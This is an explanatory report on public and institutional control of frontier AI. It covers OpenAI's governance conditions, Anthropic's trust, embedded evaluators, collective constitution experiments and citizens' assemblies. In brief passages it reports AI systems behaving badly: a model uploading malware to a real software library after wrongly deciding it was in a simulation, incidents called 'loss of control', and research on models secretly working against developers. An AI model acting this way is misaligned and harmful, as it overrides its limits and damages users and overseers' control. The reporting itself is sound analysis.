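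The attorneys general attached conditions to their approval. On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, not shareholders' financial interests. The overlap between the boards is therefore less of a problem for safety than for decisions about lobbying, prices or access, where directors still have to balance the mission against those interests. The company must also have a majority of independent directors and report publicly each year on its progress towards the mission. At least two Foundation directors had to be off the company's board within a year, and Christiano's appointment met that condition about six weeks before the deadline.

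The conditions protect the Foundation's decision rights, but they mostly give the attorneys general information. OpenAI must meet California's officials regularly and give them 21 days' notice before a change of control or mission. It does not need either attorney general to approve its models. They can sue, and California did in November 2026. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports Bonta's allegation that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". A lawsuit can change how a company behaves afterwards, but it can't prevent the incidents that led to it.

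Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, sued to undo the company's for-profit structure, remove Altman, and win more than $100 billion in damages. In May 2026, after a three-week trial, an advisory jury took less than two hours to find that he had sued too late, and the judge dismissed his claims. Musk said he would appeal. According to Tom's Hardware's *Jury throws out Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*, the jury never considered whether Altman and his colleagues had betrayed the nonprofit's mission, so the verdict doesn't settle that question.

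### The Nonprofit Commission

In April 2025, while the attorneys general were reviewing the restructuring, OpenAI convened a Nonprofit Commission, whose members included the labour organiser Dolores Huerta. It asked the commission to gather views on how OpenAI's philanthropy could address long-term social problems, but not on which models OpenAI should train or release. By OpenAI's count, the commission heard from more than 500 nonprofit and community leaders, mainly in the United States.

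In its report, published that July, the commission called for continued and stronger nonprofit oversight of OpenAI, and for a well-funded nonprofit open to public participation. In reply, OpenAI's board thanked the members and called the contributions "valuable input", but did not commit to any particular recommendation.

However, OpenAI then set up a $50 million fund for community organisations. The fund gave $40.5 million to 208 nonprofits in 2025, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation's $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). OpenAI's nonprofit had given away only about $7.6 million in 2024. In October 2025 the Foundation pledged $25 billion for health and for protecting society against AI's risks. OpenAI's chair, Taylor (2025), wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* that this built on the commission's recommendations. The commission may therefore have influenced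 how OpenAI divides some of the gains from AI, but the board chose the question and was free to accept or reject the answer, which is Level 1 on the scale that Ovadya and colleagues use.

### Anthropic and Meta

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. It has given a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, a special class of shares that lets the trust elect some of Anthropic's directors. Anthropic designed the number of directors the trust elects to grow to a majority of the board. This takes some power from investors, but gives it only to a handful of trustees who choose their own successors.

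In one respect this is a cleaner separation than OpenAI's, because the trustees who pick the directors own no shares whose value they might want to protect. But the trustees can't halt a release, as OpenAI's committee can, and must rely on the directors they elect. A large enough supermajority of Anthropic's shareholders can also change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic meant this as a failsafe in case the experiment went wrong, but it also lets investors take the power back if nearly all of them agree.

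At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg has a majority of the votes because his shares carry ten votes each, although he owns well under a fifth of the company. He can elect the directors, who are the people with the power to dismiss him. Other shareholders can put their views to a vote, but they lose if he disagrees. This at least makes it obvious who is responsible for Meta's decisions, whereas at OpenAI an outsider would have to work out whether the executives, the committee or the Foundation had made the choice. Zuckerberg could also resist investors who wanted a dangerous model released quickly, but nobody could make him do so.

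### Outside checks added in 2026

After the Hugging Face attack, AI companies began to invite embedded evaluators, outside researchers who work inside a developer and report on its safety practices. Anthropic went furthest with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They could not access customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic may demand narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's findings, and METR may publicly dispute the redactions. By contrast, SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, reviews only one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

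Altman promised in September that evaluators at OpenAI would have "employee-like access". The programme that OpenAI announced on 16 November gives four organisations (METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire) less than that. Apollo has six people inside the company for four months, studying whether models could secretly work against their developers. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for security or commercial reasons and chooses which employees Apollo can interview. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but other critics made similar complaints. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded an AI safety research group, said that none of the evaluators could read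 the company's internal messages.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation existed yet and that it expected to deepen the access over time. Under the terms, OpenAI may not ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo may publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but Apollo can tell readers when OpenAI refuses to confirm something.

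Embedded evaluators mainly provide information and cannot stop a training run or delay a release. The only decision that companies have partly handed to outsiders is what the public learns about a model. Anthropic has gone further in this than OpenAI, but even Anthropic chooses its own evaluators.

The White House accord of 29 September also leaves the companies' decision rights unchanged. Executives from Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed it, committing their companies to independent assessments of their safety controls. The accord is voluntary, although President Trump called it "morally binding". It may have encouraged companies to disclose more, since OpenAI cited it when announcing its evaluators.

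Employees have also tried to influence the companies. *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter from employees in 2026, could pressure executives but gave its signatories no power over any model. The 2023 letter at OpenAI worked because nearly the whole staff threatened to leave. Small groups have much less leverage. In early October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, for mishandling sensitive information. They then wrote to the board and the safety committee, asking OpenAI to preserve its ability to monitor advanced models and to protect open discussion of safety. OpenAI denied dismissing them for raising concerns, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*. Outsiders cannot easily judge who is right, but either way, other employees may become more cautious about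 talking to evaluators.

### For and against company control

Companies know their own systems best. After the Hugging Face attack, three outside specialists spent six days at OpenAI and had so much material to review that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than that of human researchers. People without technical training would presumably have found it harder still. This is a good reason to let engineers estimate how likely a model is to cause harm, but not to let them decide how much risk everyone else must accept or what benefits would justify it. The specialists might also have done better if they had been given six months.

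A company executive can stop a training run within minutes, while an outside body might take days to meet. But few decisions about AGI are emergencies, and a company could be allowed to halt a run on its own while needing someone else's permission to restart it.

Some details should remain secret, such as how to get a model to help with a biological weapon, and a public hearing on every release could spread them. Anthropic's agreement with METR suggests that a few vetted outsiders can see most of what they need without such details spreading, though the arrangement is only weeks old. Companies also want to protect trade secrets. Reuters reported in October that this concern had led both Anthropic and OpenAI to seek significant control over what reviewers could publish.

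It also makes sense for whoever is liable for a model to control it. If a citizens' panel approved a model that then did great damage, the victims could hardly sue the panel. But a company can remain liable without having the final say. A drug company needs a regulator's approval before it sells a medicine, and patients can still sue the company if the medicine harms them.

The main practical worry about company control is commercial pressure. OpenAI reached a valuation of $852 billion in March 2026, has been preparing to sell shares to the public and has made $1.15 trillion in long-term infrastructure commitments, according to Tom's Hardware. It needs enormous revenue, which it earns by releasing better models. The people in charge also have outside interests. *OpenAI Report Card* reports that Altman holds personal stakes worth more than $2 billion in about nine companies that do business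 with OpenAI. *Not For Private Gain* raises the concern that even the Foundation's right to extra shares could bias its safety committee towards speed.

None of this proves that money has changed a particular safety decision. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, presumably at some cost. But outsiders can more easily see when a company cancels a release than when it accepts a risk, so a few well-publicised delays are weak evidence about its other safety decisions.

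The other objection, which was behind Altman's 2016 plan for an elected board, is that the people AGI will affect have not authorised anyone at these companies to decide for them. Defenders of company control can reply that customers can leave and governments can legislate. Customers have some influence over price and how a chatbot behaves, but people who have never used ChatGPT lack that influence, and they could still lose their jobs because of it or suffer if an OpenAI agent attacks a hospital's computers.

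## Public input into the rules for model behaviour

Of the six decisions, how a model behaves by default is probably the one on which AI companies have done most to ask the public. People can judge a chatbot's answer without knowing how the system works, and developers already write the rules down, so there is a text to change. An opinion has to get through six steps before it affects a model, and the company or its partners make choices at every step:

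1. Someone recruits the participants. The company decides which countries and languages to include and whom to screen out.
2. The participants vote on statements such as "AI should be respectful", or rank sample answers. The company usually supplies the first statements or all the sample answers.
3. Researchers combine the results. The company picks the formula and decides how much agreement is enough.
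4. Staff turn the results into rules. They can reword, merge or reject what people asked for.
5. Engineers train a model on the rules. They decide how much the rules count next to other training material.
6. Researchers test whether the model behaves differently. The company chooses the tests.

### A constitution from a thousand Americans

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that works on public participation in AI, went through all six steps. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) write in *Collective Constitutional AI* that the result was, to their knowledge, the first language model fine-tuned on principles collected from the public.

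A survey company recruited 1,002 US adults to match the population by age, gender, income and region, though its tools could not match by race. The researchers turned away people who had never read about generative AI or discussed it with family and friends, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data.

Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) includes the invitation to participants, "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" Participants used Polis, an open-source website for large discussions, to post short statements and vote on each other's by choosing agree, disagree or pass. They wrote 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

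The researchers had started the discussion with 21 statements of their own, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's existing constitution. They removed duplicates, nonsense and abuse, which left 275 statements. They also removed some they considered irrelevant, such as "The AI should report illegal activity", because the model could not report anything and a new constitution would not change that. They were right about the chatbot of 2023, but by removing the statement on technical grounds they also kept the public from having a say on a question of principle, whether an AI should inform on its users. That question matters more now that AI agents can act on the internet.

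### How votes become a consensus score

The researchers did not simply take the most popular statements. Polis sorts participants into opinion groups by placing people who vote alike close together on a map and then looking for clusters. In this trial it found two groups. It then gives each statement a score for group-informed consensus:

> score = (A₁ + 1)/(V₁ + 2) × (A₂ + 1)/(V₂ + 2) × … for every group

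Here A₁ is the number of people in the first group who agreed with the statement, and V₁ is the number who voted on it. Each fraction estimates the chance that a random member of that group agrees. The added 1 and 2 keep a handful of votes from producing an extreme estimate, so a group whose only voter agreed counts as 2/3 rather than 1. The formula multiplies the fractions, so a statement needs support in every group to score well.

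An invented example shows how this differs from a majority vote:

| Statement | Group 1 | Group 2 | Overall support | Consensus score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 80 of 100 agree | 40 of 50 agree | 80% | 81/102 × 41/52 = 0.63 |
| B | 98 of 100 agree | 25 of 50 agree | 82% | 99/102 × 26/52 = 0.49 |

The majority favours B, but A has the higher consensus score because half of Group 2 did not accept B. The formula also does not weight the groups by size, so the 50 people in Group 2 have as much influence over the score as the 100 in Group 1.

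Scores fall as the number of groups grows. If 85% of every group agrees with a statement, the statement scores about 0.72 with two groups and 0.52 with four. A fixed pass mark is therefore harder to reach when the software finds more groups, even if people's opinions are no further apart.

Huang and colleagues took statements from the top of the list until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. This set the threshold at 0.723, and both A and B would have fallen below it. They acknowledged that no threshold was uniquely correct, but chose 95 ideas to keep the two constitutions comparable and to reduce the risk of training going wrong.

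*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is a kind of majority rule, since principles that most participants choose would govern everyone. The consensus score partly addresses this, because a large minority that votes together can give a statement a low score. But it does little to protect a minority that the software does not detect. If the 20 people in Group 1 who rejected A were all the disabled people in that group, A would still score well above B.

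*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) also criticises the process for offering no formal guarantees and ignoring established results in social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting. The paper suggests treating a constitution like an elected committee, with values as the candidates. Some committee voting rules guarantee seats to any group above a certain size, which would protect minorities better. But a model has to apply all its principles at once, while committee members can argue and then vote. Huang and colleagues faced this problem on a smaller scale and left the model to settle any conflicts between the principles that passed.

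The score also pushes disputed questions out of the constitution. The median statement scored 0.70, which the researchers took as a sign of common ground. Some of that agreement surely comes from how general the statements were, and the researchers conceded that people who share a principle may still disagree about how to apply it. *Living constitutions* (2026) proposes marking each provision as settled, contested or underdetermined, so that lasting disagreements stay on the record. The developer would still have to pick a side, but users could see where it had done so.

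### What Anthropic's trial changed

The researchers merged similar statements and turned them into instructions, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". Constitutional AI, Anthropic's training method, uses such instructions to pick the better of two possible answers and trains the model towards it. The researchers trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's, and kept everything else the same. Both models learned to be helpful from the same human feedback, so the public's principles shaped only part of the training.

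About half the concepts in the two constitutions overlapped. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on making answers accessible, including to people with disabilities. It also tended to describe good behaviour, while Anthropic's focused more on behaviour to avoid.

The two models did about equally well on tests of language understanding (72.3% for the public model, 72.4% for the other) and school mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%). The public model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, with a comparatively large improvement on disability. People who compared the models side by side found them about equally helpful but rated the public model 22 points lower for harmlessness, a difference that was only just statistically significant. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained the evidence that the landing was real, while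 the other declined to answer.

This was a research model, but Anthropic later added a principle from the project, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models, which came out in 2024. The project therefore changed a product, though the change was small compared with the 95 ideas in the public's text.

Anthropic has since moved to a different kind of constitution, which *Claude's new constitution* (2026) presents as a detailed description of the company's own vision for Claude. Amanda Askell, Anthropic's in-house philosopher, was the main author, and four others contributed, according to VICE's *Claude's Creator Wrote a Constitution for Claude* (2026). More than a dozen outsiders reviewed it, including a California judge, a Vatican official and the Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain. In Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity* (2026), Zittrain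 says Anthropic has been open that this is not a constitution in the legal sense of "flowing from the governed".

Anthropic chose the expert reviewers, and they did not vote, though they may well have improved the text more than a thousand survey participants could have. Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* that the constitution does not name anyone who must approve changes. He wants Anthropic to promise that it will always consult Askell and the latest Claude model, and that it will announce when it overrides either of them. His proposal would not give the public a role in amendments either.

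### OpenAI's grants and its study of the Model Spec

OpenAI announced its first programme on 25 May 2023, three days after Altman and his co-founders promised to experiment with public decision-making. In *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023), OpenAI's nonprofit offered ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in setting rules for AI democratically, "within the bounds defined by the law". The grants covered only model behaviour. According to SiliconANGLE (2023), OpenAI acknowledged that other matters, such as usage guidelines and economic effects, could also benefit from democratic oversight.

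Nearly 1,000 teams from 113 countries applied for the grants, and a committee of OpenAI employees and outside experts chose ten, with members from 12 countries. The teams tried video discussions, chatbots that interviewed people about their values, and several voting systems. The grants paid for work on methods, so the results that OpenAI published in *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) are mainly lessons for people who organise public input.

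Many teams found that people's views changed often, even from one day to the next, so a company that chooses when to ask may have some influence over the answer. People could still agree on divisive subjects. A team called Collective Dialogues worked with American participants on guidelines for AI assistants, including how assistants should discuss vaccines, and every guideline won more than 72% support among Democrats, Republicans and independents alike. In each session, a few people felt strongly that restricting an assistant's answers was always wrong, and a majority vote overruled them.

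OpenAI does not mention any resulting change to ChatGPT's rules in its account of the grants, but it did form a Collective Alignment team to build a system for incorporating public input into its models. By February 2025, the company had run pilot studies with around 1,000 people.

The team published its main study, *Collective alignment*, in August 2025. OpenAI recruited a little over 1,000 people living in 19 countries. About a third of the participants lived in the United States, and the rest lived in countries including Mexico, South Africa, India, Kenya and Japan. Without reading the Model Spec, each participant reviewed 5 to 20 invented prompts on which reasonable people might disagree, ranked four possible answers to each, explained the ranking, and wrote criteria for a good answer.

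To compare these rankings with its rules, OpenAI had a reasoning model rank the same answers by applying the Model Spec. The participants' rankings matched the model's about 80% of the time. If that figure counts pairs of answers, random guessing would have scored 50%. OpenAI admitted that the model's rankings could match people's for reasons unrelated to the Model Spec, because it had previously trained the model on data about human preferences. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

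OpenAI then looked for amendments in two ways. A reasoning model proposed changes and kept those that brought the rankings closer together, and a researcher read the responses and drafted changes. The researcher inferred from one conversation that people would want the model to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, a point the automated method missed. But no researcher could read the views of millions of people, so a larger exercise would depend more on the automated method.

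OpenAI made the final decisions in an internal review. It adopted some changes, deferred others, and rejected others on grounds of principle or feasibility. It did not show the final proposals to the participants. It also wrote that changes to rules higher in the Model Spec's hierarchy were less likely to succeed, and users and developers cannot override the highest rules. The study therefore stayed at Level 1 on Ovadya and colleagues' scale, where participants give advice at the company's request.

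In January 2026, members of the team turned the participants' criteria into a public dataset. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) kept 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria, some of which contradict each other. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion is that the model should avoid moral or religious commentary, and another is that it should include relevant Islamic context. A shorter version keeps up to four compatible, highly rated criteria per prompt, but the researchers warned that it often reflects the dominant views in the group. They offered the dataset as a tool for comparing models and stressed that the criteria were the participants' opinions, not OpenAI's.

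The grants were a one-off, but in March 2026 OpenAI wrote in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that it was still investing in collective alignment. It also credited public feedback, including these "democratic inputs", with many changes to the Model Spec since 2024. Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change, and staff from several departments approve the final text. When OpenAI rewrote the Model Spec in October, it again invited public comments, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026). More people can comment than can take part in a survey of a thousand, but the comments come only from those who feel strongly enough to write.

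### Global Dialogues

The Collective Intelligence Project also runs Global Dialogues, a series of international discussions about AI, and the series does not belong to any one developer. According to the project's *Democracy and AI*, Global Dialogues held six rounds in 2025, with more than 10,000 participants in over 70 countries. The organisers sample from different parts of the population, use AI to translate and run the discussions, and look for majority opinions and minority concerns.

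These discussions cover more than how a chatbot talks. In one result, 28% of participants agreed that an AI should override established rules or authorities if it calculates a better outcome. In another, 58% agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their local elected representatives. That is awkward for anyone who wants the public to govern AI, though people can think poorly of their representatives without wanting AI to replace them.

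The project tries to influence AI companies mainly through tests of their models, which it builds on a platform called Weval. About 1,000 American liberals, moderates and conservatives helped it define political bias in AI, and more than 70% agreed across political groups on what counts as bias. Their work produced 400 prompts and 107 criteria for judging the answers. A test like this can influence a developer that has never agreed to change its rules, because outsiders can publish the scores.

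The organisers report that Meta, the AI company Cohere, Taiwan's digital ministry, and the British and American AI safety institutes used the dialogues to check their assumptions and plan evaluations. They also report that Weval's tests influenced how developers tuned and released models in 2025. The organisers do not name a model or a rule that changed, so it is hard to tell how large the influence was. The project lists Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft Research among its partners and Google's charitable arm among its funders. It probably needs the developers' cooperation to have any effect, but that gives it a reason to avoid embarrassing them.

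Global Dialogues was still collecting responses in early 2026, according to the Collective Intelligence Project's *Global Dialogues Challenge*. The organisers planned to make it permanent that year, question the same people repeatedly, and publish an annual index of public trust.

### Who sets the questions, and who answers them

In OpenAI's 2025 study, employees chose the prompts from parts of the Model Spec that they thought people could reasonably disagree about. Participants could criticise every answer they were shown but could not raise subjects that OpenAI had left out. OpenAI acknowledged that its choice of prompts shaped the feedback, but said that specific examples drew out detailed reasoning it could compare with its rules. That is a sensible reason to use examples, but OpenAI could have let participants suggest some of them.

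Anthropic's participants could write their own statements, so the organisers had less control over the agenda. Huang and colleagues supplied 21 of the 275 statements to start the process, and doubted that these made much difference. They included them because participants in pilots without examples were often confused and went off topic.

The online panels left out more people than their headline numbers suggest. Most of the grant teams had serious trouble reaching people with poor internet access. Some also found that participants recruited online were more optimistic about AI, and that optimists were more enthusiastic about how models behave. Rappler, a team from the Philippines, struggled to transcribe group discussions because speech recognition worked badly in languages such as Tagalog. OpenAI's study required people to read English, and Anthropic's filter excluded people who had not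 followed AI at all, although AI could affect their jobs as much as anyone's. Most of these gaps skewed the panels towards people who already know and like the technology.

A wider sample would probably give different answers. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) studied 15,000 people in representative samples from five countries and found wide variation in what they wanted from a model. Another approach is to start from surveys that already reach people offline. In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) used the nationally representative Integrated Values Survey to build training data for models that they consider too Western in their values. But the survey covers people's general values, so somebody still has to work out what those values imply for a chatbot.

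Huang and colleagues wrote that their participants could not represent everyone affected by language models, or even the will of the American public. OpenAI called its study an early experiment and raised the possibility of offering several sets of defaults for people with different values. That would reduce the need for agreement on answers that affect only the user, but not on answers that harm someone else.

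Letting anyone take part would solve some of these problems, but it would also let organised groups flood the vote. Computer simulations in *Living constitutions* suggest that a process can withstand this even if half the citizens act in bad faith, provided that 75% of the members of a smaller deliberating body act in good faith. Ensuring that 75% of them do would be the difficult part in practice.

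### Whether the model does what people asked

People's stated criteria are only a rough guide to which answers they prefer. In a follow-up with 982 raters, Hitzig and colleagues used the criteria to predict which of two answers a person would choose, and were right a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% for chance. They predicted the group's overall ranking of the answers with about 75% accuracy. Some of the errors in predicting individual choices come from disagreement between people, which no single set of criteria could remove.

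A rule can also have effects that nobody voted for. Anthropic's participants wanted an impartial AI. The model trained on their principles refused political questions more often than the other model, and its recorded opinions were two to three percentage points less representative of every political group. The researchers believed the refusals caused this difference. Some participants might have been happy with a model that stayed out of politics, but others may have wanted it to explain both sides.

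The researchers also had no direct measure of whether either model followed its constitution. They inferred it from general tests and sample conversations, some designed to bring out differences. Companies cannot guarantee that their models follow their rules either. According to the Harvard Gazette, Anthropic's Mythos 5 model wrongly concluded that it was in a simulation and uploaded malware to a real software library, arguably breaking one of the strictest rules in Anthropic's constitution. Neerav Kingsland of the Anthropic Institute, the company's internal think tank, said he would not claim that Claude always follows the document.

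In March 2026 OpenAI released a set of test scenarios that cover as much of the Model Spec as possible, and reported that its newer models complied better than older ones. If public input led to a change in the Model Spec, outsiders could use similar tests to see whether the models had changed too. A simpler check would be to invite the original participants back to try the finished model and ask them whether it was what they had meant.

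### Why companies ask about tone more than release

Model behaviour is a good place to begin public input because anyone who has used a chatbot can say whether it was rude or evasive, and the company can reverse a bad rule in the next update. A decision to release a model is much harder to undo and may depend on secret details.

Developers also have commercial reasons to ask the public how a chatbot should talk rather than whether to release it. Asking how it should talk is close to market research, and the answers help to sell the product, while a public vote on release could cost a developer months of revenue. The trials cannot show which reasons mattered more, because both would lead a company to choose the same questions. A company's motives would be clearer if it let the public decide something that could cost it money.

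Rules for behaviour can still matter a great deal, since they affect how a model responds to someone who may be suicidal, or whether it will write propaganda. OpenAI is also most cautious about public input on these rules. It argues that people who judge one answer at a time cannot see the wider risks, since a permissive rule that seems harmless in a single conversation could allow political manipulation on a huge scale. That is true, but participants could consider such risks if given an explanation and enough time. OpenAI wrote that more consequential changes would need more deliberation and expert input.

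Tone may need less public input than it used to. In October 2026, OpenAI removed most of the detailed rules on style from the Model Spec. According to Infobae, OpenAI argued that answers should adapt to each user's language, culture and preferences. This is arguably better than a vote, because people who like blunt answers and people who like gentle ones can each get what they prefer. The questions left to decide collectively are then mostly about limits on model behaviour, where one person's choice can affect everyone else.

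Huang and colleagues did not address public input into companies' organisational and governance decisions. They worried that the success of their work might distract from the need for such input, or make their method seem suitable for those decisions too.

Governments could make public input on model behaviour harder to ignore. *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes that a council chosen by lottery select three model constitutions, and that certain US federal contracts go only to developers whose models follow one of them. Developers could refuse and give up the contracts. Those that accepted would have to follow rules they might not have chosen, but they would still decide when to train and release their next model.

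## Citizens' assemblies and public votes

Frazier's proposed council would be a small citizens' assembly, a group that organisers choose by lottery to mirror a population. An assembly's members hear evidence, discuss it and make recommendations, usually over several days. Far more people can take part in a public vote, but each spends much less time and effort on it. Several governments have held assemblies on AI since 2024. No AI company appears to have held a binding public vote, but Facebook let its users vote on its site rules between 2009 and 2012.

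### How an assembly works

In early 2024, Belgium convened 60 citizens to discuss AI while chairing the Council of the European Union, where the member states' governments meet. The Belgian presidency's report on the panel, *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU* (2024), describes each stage.

An assembly starts with a mandate, the question an authority asks it to answer. The Belgian foreign ministry set a very broad one, asking how AI should develop in Europe, what risks and opportunities it brings, and what politicians and companies should focus on over the next five years.

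The organisers then held two lotteries. In the first, they sent letters to 16,200 randomly chosen addresses, and 1,170 people (about 7%) volunteered. Half the letters went to people in worse-off social and economic groups, who are less likely to accept. In the second, they drew 60 volunteers to roughly match the population by region, language, sex and social background. They gave extra seats to people under 26, many of whom were about to vote in a European election for the first time, and excluded politicians and party employees. Members received €320 each, plus childcare and hotel rooms if they needed them, and only three dropped out.

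On the first weekend, members tried out 15 uses of AI and wrote down their questions, and experts from universities, business and government answered them. The organisers avoided opening with a lecture because it would have framed the subject in advance. Members spent the second weekend in small groups, working out what they wanted from AI and what they feared. On the third, experts criticised their drafts, and the members voted on each of nine messages, all of which passed almost unanimously.

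Finally, the authority responds. In Belgium, the government, EU institutions, companies and civil society groups gave feedback at a ceremony, but none of them had to adopt anything. Some authorities make a firmer promise, such as publishing an answer to every recommendation by a fixed date, with reasons for each refusal. This is still consultation, but it makes it harder for the authority to quietly ignore the result.

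The Belgian panel warned that a few mostly non-European companies, such as OpenAI, had the power to decide the direction of AI, and called such monopolies unsustainable. It wanted elected officials to make the final decisions, with advice from independent experts. Its members also wanted EU law to treat deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio) as high-risk, and were surprised to learn that the new AI Act did not. The EU had already finished negotiating the Act, and a panel held a year earlier might have had some effect on the text. In a statement on Press Club Brussels, the Belgian presidency acknowledged "some distance" between the citizens' concerns and the law.

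### What a random sample can do

If everyone in a population is equally likely to end up in a sample of *n* people, and a share *p* of the population supports a proposal, then 95% of samples will show support within this distance of *p*:

> margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

The margin of error is widest when opinion is evenly split. The table shows the margin for an even split and the chance that a sample of *n* people includes nobody from a group making up 1% of the population, which is 0.99ⁿ.

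| Members | Margin for an even split | Chance that a 1% group is absent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60 | 13 points | 55% |
| 100 | 10 points | 37% |
| 447 | 5 points | 1% |
| 1,000 | 3 points | 0.004% |

A close result in a small assembly is weak evidence of what the public would think. If 52% of the population would support a proposal after hearing the evidence, a random 100 people would have a majority against it about 31% of the time, and a random 1,000 about 10% of the time. If 60% would support it, a random 100 people would have a majority against it less than 2% of the time. An assembly could therefore count only large majorities as decisions.

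A world assembly has particular trouble representing small groups. Germany has about 1% of the world's population, so more than a third of purely random assemblies of 100 people would have no German members. Quotas can fix this, but only for groups the organisers have thought of, and there are more small groups than seats.

The arithmetic also assumes that everyone who is invited takes part, and most people don't. In Taiwan, the government sent 200,000 text messages to recruit an assembly on AI and got 1,760 valid replies, fewer than one in a hundred. It chose participants from these by age, sex and region. The Ministry of Digital Affairs reports in *「Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity」Citizens' Deliberative Assembly* that 93% of the participants needed a computer or the internet for their work, compared with 54% of employees nationally. Inviting ten times as many people in the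 same way would have reduced the margin of error but not this bias.

### Assemblies on AI

The Taiwanese assembly met online on the afternoon of 23 March 2024. In groups of about ten, its 447 participants discussed how large internet platforms should use AI against false information, and whether platforms should regulate themselves or the government should supervise them more closely. Afterwards, 85% agreed that the platforms should take primary responsibility, and 86% agreed that the government should, so their answer to the main question was unclear. They were clearer about enforcement, and 84% wanted the government to suspend AI systems that broke the standards until the systems had been reviewed and corrected.

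Audrey Tang, Taiwan's digital minister at the time, credits the assembly with a great deal, saying that its package of measures became law within two months and that deepfake investment scams fell by more than 94% in 2025. The ministry claimed less in its own report, which describes the results as corresponding to an anti-fraud bill that the cabinet had recently drafted. The bill required online advertisements to disclose deepfakes. Parliament passed it in July, nearly four months after the assembly. The assembly may have helped it pass, but a government that was already worried about scams might well have acted anyway. If the figure is right, the fall in scams is evidence that the law worked, but it is little evidence that the assembly was responsible for the law.

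In October 2023, Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab held a larger exercise, which brought together 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States for a weekend of online discussion about chatbots. They considered 38 proposals on questions such as whether a chatbot should tell users that it is a bot and whether people should be allowed to use one for romance. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) describes the participants as highly representative of the four countries. But they came from a polling company's volunteer panels, and about 60% had already used ChatGPT, which was then eleven months old, so they were probably more interested in AI than most people in those countries.

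Meta's *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (2024) presents the forum as a complement to advice from experts and others. Meta has continued the series, joining Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash in November 2025 to consult 503 people in the United States and India, according to its *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026). The participants accepted AI agents for repetitive, low-risk tasks but were wary of them in medicine and finance, and were more comfortable if the user had to give final approval. Cooperation between the six companies is useful because none of them would lose customers over a rule they all adopted. But the companies asked about the use of agents, not whether to build more capable ones, and Meta itself calls the process "public consultation".

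Public bodies and universities have held more assemblies since then, most of them small or local. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) lists 20 proposals from 40 citizens of French-speaking Switzerland, who met in November 2025. According to Bürgerrat's *Citizens' assembly on public services with AI*, 80 people in Germany were due to spend eight days between April and June 2026 on AI in public services, including care. An assembly in Snohomish County, Washington State, wrote guidelines for the county government's use of AI. According to Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government*, the assembly wanted citizens to stay involved in fundamental decisions about that use, and the county council received its report in July 2026.

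The recent panel with the widest geographic reach had about 150 members from all 27 EU countries. It ended after three months with 23 recommendations on strengthening democracy, and AI was only one of its topics. The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy* reports that the European Commission said the proposals would inform its work.

None of these bodies could decide whether a company trains or releases a model. They mostly discussed how people and governments should use AI, partly because the authorities that convened them had no power over training either. The Snohomish assembly's recommendations probably had the best chance of being followed in full, because the council that received its report also runs the offices that would use the AI.

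### Does deliberation make people wiser?

A common objection is that members of the public know too little about AI to govern it. The Taiwanese participants took a short quiz before and after their discussion. Their average score rose slightly, from 3.5 correct answers to 4.0, but an afternoon's discussion did not make them experts.

Participants' opinions changed more than their knowledge. The share who thought AI had a positive effect on daily life rose by 9 points to 77%, and the share who thought it had a negative effect rose by 19 points to 35%. Many people seem to have left with more mixed feelings. Support for making platforms disclose their algorithms fell from 83% that morning to 56% by the evening, perhaps because participants had heard the case against it.

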